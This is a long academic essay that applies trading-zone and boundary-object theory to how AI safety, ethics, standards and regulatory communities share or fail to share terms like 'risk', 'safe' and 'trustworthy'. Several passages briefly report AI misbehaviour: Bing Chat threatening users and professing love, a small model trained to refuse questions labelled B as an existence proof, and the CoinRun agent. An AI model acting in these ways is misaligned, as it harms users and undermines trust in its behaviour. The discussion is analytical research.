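The standards organisations reply that participation is open. The JRC reports that the Commission's request for standards explicitly required measures to bring in small companies and groups that represent society. JTC 21 set up a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a guide to current work. CEN-CENELEC stresses that the enquiry stage remains open to all national members and stakeholders. These measures make it easier to find out about a draft, but they do not pay anyone to spend years in the meetings where experts write the definitions.

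Price is another barrier. ISO/IEC 22989 is unusual in being free, but its draft amendment on generative AI costs at least €20.60 from the German standards body, and EN 18286 is also for sale. A free sample of the draft on risk management contains its scope and many of its definitions, but not the clauses on how to estimate risk or decide whether it is acceptable. A researcher who wanted to criticise the method would have to buy the document or know somebody on a committee.

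In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The case began when two campaign groups asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. ISO says it charges for standards because sales help to pay for writing and maintaining them.

No one knows how many people the prices keep away. An ISO/IEC JTC 1 report on free access found that the organisations collect too little data to judge its value. It also recommended reviewing the criteria for making a standard free, so that committees can apply them consistently.

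## Trading-zone theory: cooperation without shared meanings

Trading-zone theory suggests that groups that disagree about what their words mean can still work together if they agree on a limited set of things to do. Cooperation would then often not require settling a term's meaning before people rely on it, as standards bodies try to do. The theory began in the history of physics as an answer to a puzzle about the word "mass".

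### How physicists who disagreed about mass could compare results

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that a scientific revolution changes the meanings of basic terms. In Newton's physics a body's mass is fixed, while in Einstein's, as physicists then described it, mass grows with speed. Kuhn thought no neutral language could express both meanings without loss, a condition known as incommensurability. If he was right, it is hard to see how an experiment could decide between the two theories, since their supporters would disagree about what it measured.

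In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison makes the puzzle harder before solving it. Twentieth-century theorists, experimenters and instrument makers had their own journals and conferences, and often disagreed about which particles existed and what would prove it. By Kuhn's criteria, they should have failed to understand one another even within a single year, yet they regularly did physics together.

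Early experiments on fast electrons are an example. Max Abraham thought the electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz agreed about the source of the mass but thought that electrons flattened as they moved. Einstein started from measurements with clocks and rulers and did not try to derive mass from electromagnetism. Kaufmann and Bucherer sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields to measure their mass, and all three theorists accepted that the results mattered. When Kaufmann's results contradicted Lorentz's predictions, Lorentz was ready to abandon the flattening hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but calculated predictions for it anyway.

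The philosopher Paul Feyerabend suggested that scientists with different theories might translate between them very fast. Galison looked for signs of this in the physicists' published and unpublished papers, but found no case of, for example, Einstein calculating in Lorentz's way or Lorentz in Einstein's. The physicists seem to have agreed on a procedure and on which numbers to compare, and set aside the question of what mass is.

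### From exchange to a new language

Galison took the idea of trade from anthropology. In the Cauca Valley in Colombia, some peasants believed that a godparent who hid a banknote in their hand during a christening could have the note baptised instead of the child. They believed that when the godparent spent the note, it would return with other notes from the recipient's pocket. Landowners thought of money as neutral capital. A peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, because the two had to agree only on the exchange.

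A trading zone is a setting in which groups coordinate by agreeing that one thing can be exchanged for another, without having to agree on what either thing means or is for. Galison (2010) calls this "incomplete coordination" in *Trading with the Enemy*. In physics, for instance, theorists give experimenters predictions and get results in return. A theorist may be convinced that a predicted particle exists, while the experimenter regards it as one more hypothesis to test on the next run of data.

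Each group simplifies its language for outsiders to make exchange possible. For example, in the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell's textbook on quantum field theory grew into two volumes. The first, written with experimenters in mind, gives rules for drawing diagrams, turning them into a formula, and calculating how likely a given collision is. The second contains the proofs and the difficult cases. The simplified version is not easy, and some of its calculations are longer than the proofs in the second volume.

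The two volumes even use the Greek letter psi for different things. In the first, it stands for the wave function of a single particle. In the second, it is an operator, defined at every point in space and time, that can create and destroy particles. Experimenters and theorists can still agree on how electrons scatter, because they need only the rules of calculation for that.

If groups keep trading, their stripped-down talk can develop into a language. It may begin as a jargon of a few shared terms and grow into a pidgin, a simplified language that is nobody's mother tongue. A pidgin becomes a creole when it is rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. The Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea used a simple form of their language to trade pots for game. Under British rule, police who were often not native speakers adopted and extended it, and prisoners took it home to their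 villages. People eventually used this "Police Motu" on the radio and in everyday life.

Galison thinks biochemistry developed in much the same way out of biology and chemistry, and students can now train in it from the start. But many contact languages die out. Some Korean-English pidgins disappeared when the Korean War ended. "Neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build after 1945, more or less disappeared too. Galison mentions a conjecture that a pidgin is more stable when at least three languages contribute to it, because no single group can then easily reabsorb it.

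### Radar

In late 1940 a laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build radar around a British device that produced microwaves. Physicists and electrical engineers worked at adjacent desks. One experimental physicist complained that seminars were not detailed enough and that written reports were too detailed or went unread. The physicist wanted people to learn by working in the same group.

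The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger had to give the engineers a way to calculate how microwaves behave in metal pipes and cavities. Ordinary circuit theory failed because microwaves are about as long as the components, so the energy radiates away. Schwinger could start from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but solving them for each shape of pipe was far too slow for engineers.

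An engineer who cares only about how a loudspeaker responds to an electrical signal can replace it, on paper, with a few simple components that respond in the same way. Engineers call these components an equivalent circuit. Schwinger learned to do the same for microwaves. The physicists worked out the fields in a junction between pipes and expressed the result as an equivalent circuit, so the engineers could use ordinary algebra instead of solving Maxwell's equations. Galison does not count this as translation, because these circuits had not existed in either group's earlier work.

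After the war Schwinger returned to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. No one could hope to calculate what happened at arbitrarily high energies, so in 1947 Schwinger treated these processes like the inside of a microwave junction. He absorbed the details that no experiment could detect into a few parameters and calculated only what physicists could measure. This became part of renormalisation, the method that lets the theory give finite and very precise predictions.

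The evidence for the engineers' influence comes partly from Schwinger's own recollection, and he could have exaggerated the connection. But Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who did similar work on radar in Japan and reformulated the theory independently, also said that radar had been important. Richard Feynman, who found a third version, had spent the war working on the atomic bomb, so radar was probably not the only route to the idea.

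### A disagreement over one number

The war made the radar engineers and physicists cooperate, but Galison's other main case began with a quarrel between two groups of academics who did not need each other.

Since the nineteenth century, mathematicians called enumerative geometers had tried to count the curves of a given type that fit in a given space. In one famous problem, there were 2,875 curves of the simplest type, and in 1986 a mathematician found 609,250 of the next type, the conics. Two Norwegian mathematicians then wrote a computer program to count the curves of the third degree. Meanwhile, string theorists, physicists who describe particles as tiny strings, found that their calculations of how strings scatter produced the same kind of count. They offered to supply the counts up to the tenth degree within hours.

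In 1990, by Galison's dating, the two groups compared their answers for the third degree:

| Group | Number of curves |
|---|---|
| String theorists | 317,206,375 |
| Mathematicians | 2,682,549,425 |

Neither group could follow the other's method, but both could see that their numbers differed. Soon afterwards the Norwegians found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave 317,206,375. The mathematicians wanted to know how the physicists had done it, and the physicists wanted to understand the spaces their strings occupied. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. Galison describes the number as the smallest imaginable trading zone.

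The groups cooperated with almost no understanding of each other's work, but they agreed on what the number counted, so they knew that at least one of them was wrong. Groups that share only an ambiguous term, like the two officials who agreed to fund "AI security", have no such sign that something is wrong.

### Trade between unequal groups

The word "trade" suggests a voluntary bargain between equals, and critics have objected that it hides differences in power. Galison replies that the physicists and engineers in the radar laboratory did not trade as equals. The physicists had far more prestige and controlled the programme, yet the engineers' way of calculating spread to the most abstract part of physics.

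Some linguists have argued that when unequal groups create a shared language, the dominant group tends to supply the words and the subordinate group the grammar. Galison suggests that the radar laboratory may have followed a similar pattern, with the physicists supplying the terms and the engineers the rules for calculating with them. He calls this pattern suggestive and doubts that it is universal, which is sensible given that it rests on one case in physics. If the pattern is common, a glossary is a poor record of who influenced whom, because it lists the stronger group's words and leaves out the weaker group's methods.

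This defence would not cover a group so powerful that it contributes everything and takes nothing back, like a laboratory that imports all its staff and equipment and ignores the local people. Galison doubts that this extreme case exists, since even slave-owning societies changed under the influence of the people they enslaved.

### Four kinds of trading zone

In *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) think that Galison described only one of several ways to solve the problem of communication between groups. They use "trading zone" only where groups have real difficulty translating, and call other exchanges simply trade. They classify trading zones by whether the groups cooperate willingly and whether their cultures merge, a scheme they first published in 2007.

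| | Cultures merge | Cultures stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Inter-language: the groups create a new common language, as in biochemistry | Fractionated: the groups share only an object, or only a language |
| **Coerced** | Subversive: one language gradually displaces the others, as Windows did among computer users | Enforced: one group directs another that need not understand the purpose, as with galley slaves |

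The classification makes it harder to draw conclusions from a common vocabulary. Two groups may use the same words because they developed them together or because one group had no practical alternative to adopting the other's, and a list of their shared terms would look the same in either case.

In a fractionated zone, people can share a language without sharing the work, an ability Collins calls interactional expertise. A review in American Scientist (2008) describes it as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk", in contrast to contributory expertise, which is enough skill to take a full part in the activity. A sociologist with interactional expertise in physics could discuss an experiment with physicists and pass for one of them, as long as they didn't have to do a calculation or make a repair. Collins claims to have reached this level in gravitational-wave physics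 without engaging with the mathematics.

Whether this is possible depends on how people learn a language. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, accepts that a community's language depends on what its members' bodies can do, but argues that an individual can learn it without the same abilities. The philosopher Evan Selinger, in an exchange listed in Cardiff University's *Publications*, objects that Collins underestimates the body's role in acquiring language. *On interactional expertise* makes the more practical criticism that Collins puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level, which makes the category less useful.

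### Ambassadors, recruits and contractors

It would take a lot of time for everyone in one group to learn another's language, so Collins and colleagues' later paper adds the ambassador, whom one group sends to live with another long enough to learn how its members think. Gravitational-wave physicists, for example, sent some members to spend time with astronomers because they needed astronomers to point telescopes quickly at the source of a possible signal. These ambassadors could then predict how astronomers would react to a proposal. In a December 2016 email, one physicist agreed with colleagues that their astronomer partners would rather receive too many alerts than too few.

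A group can also recruit people from the other field, as the gravitational-wave physicists did with astrophysicists. Collins and colleagues call this referred expertise. Unlike ambassadors, who have to learn about the other field, recruits already know how their old colleagues think and have to learn the new group's language.

Sometimes one group needs only a product from another. A contractor can install a seismometer of a specified sensitivity without knowing that physicists will use it to discard data spoiled by earth tremors. This "deliverables" model works if the customer can describe the product completely in advance. Collins and colleagues once hired a software firm to write a program for their experiments, expecting it to adapt as it came to understand the research. The firm did only what the contract specified and charged extra for changes, so the researchers employed their own programmer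 to finish the job. Collins and colleagues are even more pessimistic about multidisciplinary projects in which many specialists each deliver a part and nobody understands how the parts fit together.

Gravitational-wave physics also had a dispute over a word. Astronomers objected to "observatory" in the name of LIGO, the American detector project, complaining that LIGO was a physics experiment and had not observed anything. The ambassadors and recruits did not have to settle the question to organise joint observations. Once LIGO detected gravitational waves, it became an observatory by the astronomers' standards too, and the two communities began to merge.

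### Boundary objects

Groups can also coordinate through a shared object that each uses for its own purposes. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, which depended on amateur collectors, professional scientists and administrators. They called the things that connected these groups boundary objects. Each group can adapt a boundary object to its own needs, but all of them still recognise it as the same thing. Its structure is loose when the groups use it together and tighter when one group uses it alone.

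Star and Griesemer distinguished four types of boundary object. A repository is an ordered collection, such as the museum's specimens, from which each group can take what it needs. An ideal type is a simplified picture, such as a diagram or an atlas. Coincident boundaries enclose the same area but different contents. For example, a collector and a biologist agreed on where California was but might care about different things inside it. Standardised forms make people in different places record the same information. The museum also needed standard methods of collecting, because a specimen is of little use to a scientist without a record of where it came from.

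In Galison's view, boundary objects, unlike trading languages, have almost no grammar. People can collect and compare them, but they do not combine them by rules to produce something new, as physicists do with diagrams. That may be why biochemistry became a discipline and the museum's collections did not.

The term "boundary object" has become rather vague. In a 2010 article, *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star complained that most writers had kept only the idea of flexible interpretation and neglected the working arrangements around the object. Collins and colleagues also warn that people often use the term loosely, without explaining anything by it. Almost any word with two meanings is open to interpretation, but it is a boundary object only if groups also do some joint work with it and recognise it as the same thing when they do.

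### How much meaning do people have to share?

The comparison with trading peoples has a weakness. Neighbours who have traded for generations share much of their history and many practices, so their differences may not be very deep. Complete strangers may differ more, but they are a poor model for scientists, who have all been to university and learned similar mathematics. Perhaps scientists cooperate because of this common education, and the trading zone explains less than it seems to.

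In *Trading Zones Between Thick and Thin*, the anthropologist David Zeitlyn (2026) defends Galison with the extreme case of silent trade. One group leaves goods in a neutral place and goes away. The other puts its own goods beside them, and both adjust their piles until each is willing to take the other's. The groups never meet or speak, and they may understand the transaction quite differently. But Zeitlyn concedes that even silent traders need some common idea of exchange, or the second group would take the first pile as a gift.

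Zeitlyn also mentions a more troubling example. In Macao, Portuguese and Chinese people dealt with each other for centuries while disagreeing about whether handing over a child for money was evidence of slavery. Neither side changed its view, but trade continued, so by Galison's standard they coordinated successfully. However, the meaning of the transaction mattered a great deal to the child, who was not one of the traders.

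Nordmann (1999), in *Establishing Commensurability*, argues that coordination can also work in the opposite direction from the one Galison describes. In the eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin explained electricity by a single fluid. A body with more than its normal amount was "plus", and one with less was "minus". Robert Symmer believed in two opposing powers, so for him a "minus" body had a surplus of one power and did not lack anything.

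Georg Christoph Lichtenberg proposed writing the two states as +E and −E, with a rule that both sides could accept: equal amounts cancel out.

(+E) + (−E) = 0

Franklin's followers could read this as a surplus filling a deficit, and Symmer's as two powers in balance. Physicists could then calculate without deciding how many fluids there were, and they gradually stopped asking. Galison's physicists worked out local agreements without changing their general theories. Lichtenberg instead introduced one notation for everyone, and each side gave it its own physical meaning.

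Nordmann doubts that working together would have been enough. Lichtenberg and Alessandro Volta used the same apparatus and admitted that both theories could explain it, but Volta still insisted on a single fluid. Somebody had to design a notation that favoured neither side. The case still supports a large part of Galison's theory, because physicists cooperated without agreeing on what charge was. It also suggests that people can create neutral terms deliberately, although Lichtenberg failed to do so for two rival theories of chemistry.

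Nordmann further questions whether scientific pidgins are separate languages or just shorthand for a more precise theory that scientists have in mind throughout. Only a close study of texts could decide this. Nordmann also doubts that science is as disunited as Galison believes. Rival groups of physicists wanted the strengths of each other's methods, and Nordmann takes this as a sign that they shared an ideal of what science should achieve.

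### What would count against the theory

The theory mainly predicts that groups can complete a limited task together while still defining its key terms differently in their own work. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's study of water disputes in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribes, environmentalists and farmers had irreconcilable values and some early meetings "exploded". The groups eventually negotiated over a limited set of recommendations without giving up those values. Galison admits that nobody yet understands why some disputes can move forward this way and others cannot.

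The prediction would be undermined if the members of most successful projects had agreed on definitions beforehand, or if projects regularly broke down because their members had not. The idea of contact languages can be tested separately, by comparing the documents a group writes for outsiders with those it writes for itself. If both used the same terms and arguments, there would be little reason to speak of a pidgin.

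Such tests are easy to evade once the outcome is known. Galison allows that a jargon may never develop, that a pidgin may die, and that some scientists, such as Lord Kelvin, do not belong to a single subculture. These qualifications are reasonable, but with enough of them the theory could fit almost any outcome. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the projects before knowing their outcomes, and ask members of each group separately which borderline cases a term covers. They could repeat the questions when the work ended and check whether the successful projects were the ones in which the answers had converged.

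## Meeting points between the AI communities

In the past few years, several writers have described parts of AI research and regulation as trading zones or boundary objects. Most propose a place where the communities could meet, and only a few report what happened when people met.

### Safety cases

In 2024 a group of AI safety researchers suggested on an online forum that safety cases could bring together three groups that seldom cooperate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Applied researchers would build the argument from tests of a particular model. Basic researchers, who study why neural networks behave as they do, would treat its weak points as research questions. Policymakers would write the requirements into law. The proposers call a safety case a boundary object because each group could read it in its own way.

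The proposal for AI safety cases is modeled on nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designers of a new reactor to show a theoretical risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and an official guide sets out acceptable methods of calculation. Engineers can meet this demand because physicists understand reactors. Nobody understands advanced AI that well, and the proposers admit that robust safety cases for the most capable systems are still hypothetical.

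A safety case about a rare catastrophe has a serious weakness as a meeting point, because it gives no clear signal that something is wrong. The radar engineers and physicists could see whether their device detected an aircraft, and the string theorists and geometers could see that their two numbers differed. But a researcher and a regulator who understand "safe enough" differently may find out only after an accident.

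The proposal also gives no role to ethics researchers or the people a system affects. A safety case for the emergency-department model could include the claim that its errors are no more frequent for one racial group than for another, but somebody would have to add that at the start. The developer usually writes the document and so largely decides what "safe" covers. Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, critically examines the wider practice of importing norms and governance frameworks from established disciplines to address AI's harms. Safety cases show one way this can go wrong. As Khlaaf and Myers West complained, AI companies often keep the name but drop the specific use.

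### A space between fields

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, finds an existing trading zone inside AI safety. It combines three studies. One examines how technical experiments, such as stress tests and existence proofs, make speculative risks about rogue AI tangible. The small language model that researchers trained to refuse questions labelled B would probably count as an existence proof, because it showed that such a failure can happen. Another study maps collaborations and finds that people with hybrid credentials link universities to companies. The third looks at job advertisements, in which organisations have to describe a suitable candidate for work that nobody has fully defined.

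The paper concludes that the ambiguities of AI safety are productive rather than signs of immaturity or deception. They belong to a "space between fields" where universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments collaborate and exchange capital, which in sociology includes reputation and credentials as well as money.

These studies examine real experiments, people and advertisements rather than proposals, but they cannot show how well the people involved understood one another. Some of this contact may be what Collins, Evans and Gorman call simply "trade", since a researcher who leaves a university for an AI company usually keeps the same technical vocabulary. The ambiguity of "AI safety" may also be more useful to employers than to applicants. A company can use the term to advertise a job that consists of testing whether a chatbot refuses rude requests, and someone who hoped to work on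 loss of control may learn this only after accepting the job.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a company develops or tests a product under the guidance of a public authority. Financial regulators have used sandboxes since 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, describe three groups that have to work together there:

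| Group | What it brings | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Knowledge of its own system | Knowledge of which tests the law calls for and what the results mean |
| Technical assessors | The ability to turn legal requirements into tests | A ready-made test environment, and the context to interpret a result |
| National authority | Knowledge of the law | Technical expertise in assessing AI |

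Neither the company, the assessor nor the authority can judge a system alone. An assessor may find that a program detects objects with 99% accuracy, which could be enough for a security camera that sends alerts but is unacceptable for a self-driving car that must notice pedestrians. The company therefore provides access to its system, the assessor provides results, and the authority interprets the law. The authority also has the most influence over the terms, because it will keep supervising the market after the company leaves. The three groups do not include patients, job applicants or others whom the system affects.

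*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary. Legislators cannot say in advance what every abstract requirement means for every system, and if they fix the details too early, nobody learns from experience. In a sandbox, the groups can work out a meaning together. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want them to have "boundary negotiating artifacts", things people use to argue about a meaning they have not yet settled. A shared display of test results could be one.

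The argument is reasonable, but the uncertainty costs companies money while the authorities learn. It also conflicts with the purpose of a law. Trading zones produce local agreements, which was no problem for physicists in one laboratory. But if "robust" comes to mean different things in two countries' sandboxes, a company could pass in one and fail in the other. Landa-Oregi and colleagues mention a European Parliament warning that providers might choose the less strict sandbox.

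Landa-Oregi and colleagues have built a software tool for these meetings. It leads users from a legal requirement to a metric, offers a catalogue of tests, shows everyone the results and produces a report. They improved the tool over three rounds of design. Their description of the three groups draws on their experience of assessing AI for industry. They left a qualitative evaluation for later, so it is unclear whether the tool helps a regulator and an engineer understand each other.

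### Standards committees

Experts on the European standards committee, JTC 21, contribute technical knowledge and gain influence over a text that companies will follow. In return, the European Commission gets details that it could not easily write itself. The committee cannot change some important definitions, such as that of "risk", because the AI Act sets them.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that information can also flow from standards drafters to legislators, because trying to write a specification shows whether a legal requirement is workable. Legislators did respond to the drafters' difficulties, though only by postponing rules.

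According to the expert who sits on both JTC 21 and the international committee, SC 42, one clear benefit of compulsion was that it exposed the disagreement over "risk", which voluntary cooperation had not done.

### Associations and workshops

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name refers to both research communities, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Conference speakers need less agreement on terms than collaborators on a joint project, where different meanings of "safe" could cause the work to fail. No study seems to have examined whether the association's members change how they use words, or who among them decides what counts as safe and ethical.

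In February 2024, academics from several disciplines held a workshop on an interdisciplinary glossary of AI ethics. Their main example was "fairness", and the discussion moved from mathematical measures, such as equal error rates, to questions of justice and representation that no single measure covers. Queen Mary University of London's *Terminology in AI and Ethics* reports broad agreement on the difficulties but no agreed definition, and recommends continuing discussion rather than "static definitions".

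### A team that studied its own disagreements

*Making problems* (Moats, Holtrop and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of contact between disciplines in AI ethics, though its six authors mainly observed themselves. Their backgrounds include sociology, anthropology, philosophy and computer science. In 2020 they began a project to map the field of AI ethics from its publications. They also ran two online focus groups of five to seven people, one on criminal justice and one on radiology. At the end of the project, each author listed the moments when it had changed direction, and they compared the lists.

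The lists pointed to four turning points, each of which began with a disagreement. An early disagreement was about the word "interdisciplinarity". David Moats, who started the project, had assumed it meant direct collaboration between people from different fields. Others thought it might include a computer scientist working alone on ethical questions. The team left the definition open and decided to study the different forms interdisciplinarity takes.

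They also disagreed about what belongs to AI ethics. A search for papers that mentioned both artificial intelligence and ethics found only 1,287. The team eventually gave each relevant term a score and kept the 5,455 papers with at least 5 points from a list of AI terms and 5 from a list of ethics terms. "Ethics" was worth 5 points, "risk" 3, and "safety" 1, the lowest score on the list. A paper on AI whose only ethics terms were "risk" and "safety" would have scored 4 on the ethics list and been excluded. The team wanted a query that respected the field's diversity, but its scores still marginalized AI safety.

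Another turning point came when Moats said that a map of the papers did not "work", and a colleague, Ludo Waltman, asked what that meant. Moats was looking for opposing camps, as in a debate on social media, while Waltman was interested in general patterns. They agreed to use the maps to start conversations with people in the field.

In the focus groups, participants mostly criticised the maps for leaving out their own subjects, but one described asking colleagues to define some overloaded terms. A social scientist replied that the terms should stay open so that everybody could connect with them, which ended the discussion for this participant. Another participant, also a social scientist, was annoyed by the story and disagreed that people should define their terms first, saying that finding out where a term is unclear is part of the process. Many members of the field told the team that discussions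 often stay within disciplines, even in joint projects and at FAccT.

Moats and colleagues conclude that disagreements about words can improve research by making people reconsider the problem. They advise funders not to promote shared terminology, partly because early definitions favour disciplines that reason from first principles over those that start from observation.

Such general advice rests on rather thin evidence. The team started from the turning points and looked for the disagreements behind them, so it would have missed any disagreement that did not lead to one. The project was also part-time, had no deadlines, and involved people who had come to trust one another. A committee that has to support a law cannot leave the meaning of "risk" open in the same way. Still, the team worked productively without settling what its central term meant, as trading-zone theory predicts.

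### What kind of zones these are

The classification by Collins, Evans and Gorman is based on whether groups cooperate willingly and whether their cultures merge. The table gives the classification of each meeting point.

| Meeting point | Type of zone | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Fractionated | The groups would share a document but keep their own methods | Proposal only |
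| AI safety as a space between fields | Early inter-language | People with hybrid careers share new terms, such as "reward hacking" | Observed through papers, collaborations and job advertisements |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Fractionated | Companies choose to enter, and each group keeps its profession | Needs observed; benefits only proposed |
| Standards committees | Subversive | The law's vocabulary displaces others in the documents companies need | Observed in drafts and one expert's account |
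| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Fractionated at most | Membership is voluntary and requires no common language | Apparently not studied |
| The AI ethics mapping project | Fractionated | The team shared maps and data but kept different approaches | Observed by its own members |

Some of these zones could change category. If a law made safety cases compulsory, developers might write them without accepting their purpose, and the zone would become enforced. The classification of the standards committees is the most debatable. Experts join them voluntarily, and SC 42 still uses its own definition of risk, so the law's vocabulary has replaced the others only where European companies have to show compliance.

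### Four meanings of "trustworthy"

Many governments want "trustworthy AI", but there is no widespread agreement on what that means. *The epistemologies of trust* (Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a better technical definition would not solve this, because people start from different worldviews. It bases this argument on discussions among leaders of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University, and distinguishes four positions. The technocratic view treats trust as something to measure, the relational view treats it as a kind of social contract, and the critical view sets it against power. The pragmatic view equates trust with "pedestrian verification", presumably meaning routine checks.

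People holding any of the four views could agree that a hospital should use only trustworthy AI to sort emergency patients. One might then ask for the model's error rates, and another might ask whether patients and nurses have a say in how the hospital uses it. A third might ask who gains power from it, and a fourth whether a nurse can check a ranking during a busy shift.

At least two of the views are hard to combine. In the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), a news item about the paper, Alexa Alice Joubin says that trust lies in the relationship between users and AI applications and is not a simple property of a machine. If she is right, testing the model alone could not show that it is trustworthy.

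A discussion at one university can show that these views exist, but not how common they are. *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI, gives some indication for that field. Of these papers, 66 ignore the social and technical system around the AI and concentrate on things like principles and measurements. The other 16 emphasise that trust is a relationship or a process.

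*The epistemologies of trust* calls trust a boundary object and recommends a pluralistic approach that acknowledges the contradictions. This may work for people who have talked long enough to know that they disagree, as the university's institute leaders had. But a company and a patients' group that read "trustworthy" in the same policy may never find out that they understand the word differently.

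### Counterfeit boundary objects

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) call a word a "counterfeit boundary object" if it lets communities cooperate while each wrongly believes that the other reads it the same way. They argue that AI governance has borrowed many such words, including "learning", "memory", "values" and "trust", from psychology and the study of organisations.

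"Learning" is the clearest example Lasser-Chere and colleagues give. A person who learns changes through experience, and training also changes a model, so they accept the word for training. But people easily go from saying that a model learned something in training to saying that it learns from its users, even though the weights of a released model normally stay fixed. Suppose a hospital lets a booking agent cancel operations after six months without a mistake, as it might let a new clerk do. The clerk has gained experience and perhaps judgement, while the agent has shown only that it can handle the kinds of request it has received so far.

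Their opening case is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which professed love for a journalist and threatened users within days of its release in February 2023. Microsoft described the model as "confused" by long conversations. It limited their length, had the system disconnect when users mentioned feelings, and introduced modes called Precise, Balanced and Creative. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think these measures suit a confused person with a temperament. A statistical description might have drawn attention to other measures, such as software that detects when a model's outputs drift from their normal range. They acknowledge that limiting conversations makes technical sense however the model is described, and that they cannot show that different words would have changed Microsoft's decisions.

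Their main example is the AI Act, where the evidence is mixed. The Act prohibits certain systems that use "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and they say this wording directs regulators towards the intentions of a machine. But the prohibition applies to people who sell or use such a system, and it covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator can rely on the effect. They also object that a system can "perform consistently", as Article 15 requires, and be consistently wrong. They are right, as the CoinRun agent shows, but the same article also requires accuracy. Their complaint about the phrase "continue to learn" seems mistaken by their own standard if the phrase refers to systems whose weights change after release.

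"Emotion recognition" is a better example. The Act's preamble expresses "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of these systems, yet the Act defines them as systems for identifying or inferring emotions or intentions. Lasser-Chere and colleagues say the systems really classify patterns in faces and voices. An engineer might use the term as a convenient name for this, while a shop that buys the software believes it can tell which customers are angry.

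They find the same problem in the United States, where NIST's framework for managing AI risk is organised around "trustworthy AI". In their view, this encourages a single judgement of a system's character and draws attention away from continuous checks. However, the framework also calls for monitoring after deployment.

None of these cases shows a counterfeit boundary object operating in practice, because the definition depends on what each group believes about the other's reading, and Lasser-Chere and colleagues analyse documents without asking the people who use them. They acknowledge this and call their work conceptual. Two of the three researchers work for Redpanda, a software company that has designed the kind of safeguard they recommend, a system for controlling AI agents from outside.

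A researcher could look for a real case by asking members of each group what a term covers and what they expect the other group to say. The term would be counterfeit if the groups' answers differed but both had expected them to match. "AI security", as used by the two officials who agreed to fund it, would probably meet this test, even though the term did not come from psychology.

The comparison with trading zones is not entirely fair to Galison. According to Lasser-Chere and colleagues, communities in a trading zone develop their own local meanings for shared words, while a counterfeit boundary object comes from another discipline and brings hidden assumptions. But ideas and words also move between groups in trading zones. The radar physicists adopted the engineers' equivalent circuits, and a dominant group may supply most of the words in a contact language. Traders also need not know that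 they disagree. The Colombian landowner could sell eggs without knowing that the customer believed the banknote had been baptised. Star and Griesemer likewise required groups only to recognise a boundary object as the same thing, not to know that they interpret it differently.

Whether the hidden difference affects the exchange matters more. The eggs cost the same whatever the customer believes about the banknote, but the hospital's decision about its booking agent depends on what "learned" means. Lasser-Chere and colleagues have identified a danger that gets little attention in Galison's theory, although they attribute it too narrowly to words that cross between disciplines.

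### Could a few people act as ambassadors?

Someone who knows how both groups interpret a term could point out when they only appear to agree, before anyone relies on that agreement. A few authors connect AI safety with AI ethics, but mostly because they have many co-authors. Those connections do not show that they can predict how the other field would react to a proposal, as the gravitational-wave physicists' ambassadors could with astronomers. A researcher could test whether they can by asking them to predict how people in each field would classify borderline cases, then comparing the predictions with those people's answers.

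The physicists also had an organisation that could send people to the astronomers and act on what they reported. AI safety has no such organisation, so a bridge author who discovers that ethics researchers mean something else by "transparency" has no obvious place to report it. The expert who belongs to both SC 42 and JTC 21 is better placed, because each committee has a text it can change.

The experience of Moats and colleagues suggests that an outsider can sometimes help people from different fields understand each other. Tjitske Holtrop, an anthropologist, could not see the difference between the two kinds of map and attended a technical meeting that would not normally have included a non-specialist. When Waltman joked that Moats was looking for controversy, Holtrop asked whether Waltman was looking for harmony. The question helped the others notice what they had been assuming, and Holtrop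 did not need to be fluent in either of their fields to ask it.

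## How biomedicine built shared vocabularies

Biologists and doctors have spent decades writing down shared meanings, often as ontologies, which are controlled sets of concepts with definitions, identifiers and stated relations. They have done so because a computer that searches several databases cannot judge which entries to compare, so the same thing needs the same label in each database. Einstein and Lorentz could disagree about what mass was because people who knew both theories chose which numbers to compare.

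### The Gene Ontology

In the late 1990s, biologists who studied yeast, fruit flies and mice kept separate databases and described genes differently. According to *Ontologies for Bioinformatics*, the databases even had competing concepts of a gene. Genome sequencing made these differences a practical problem. By comparing the complete genomes of yeast and a nematode worm, biologists could infer the functions of about 12% of the worm's genes from similar genes in yeast. Computers could automate such inferences only if the databases described gene function in the same terms.

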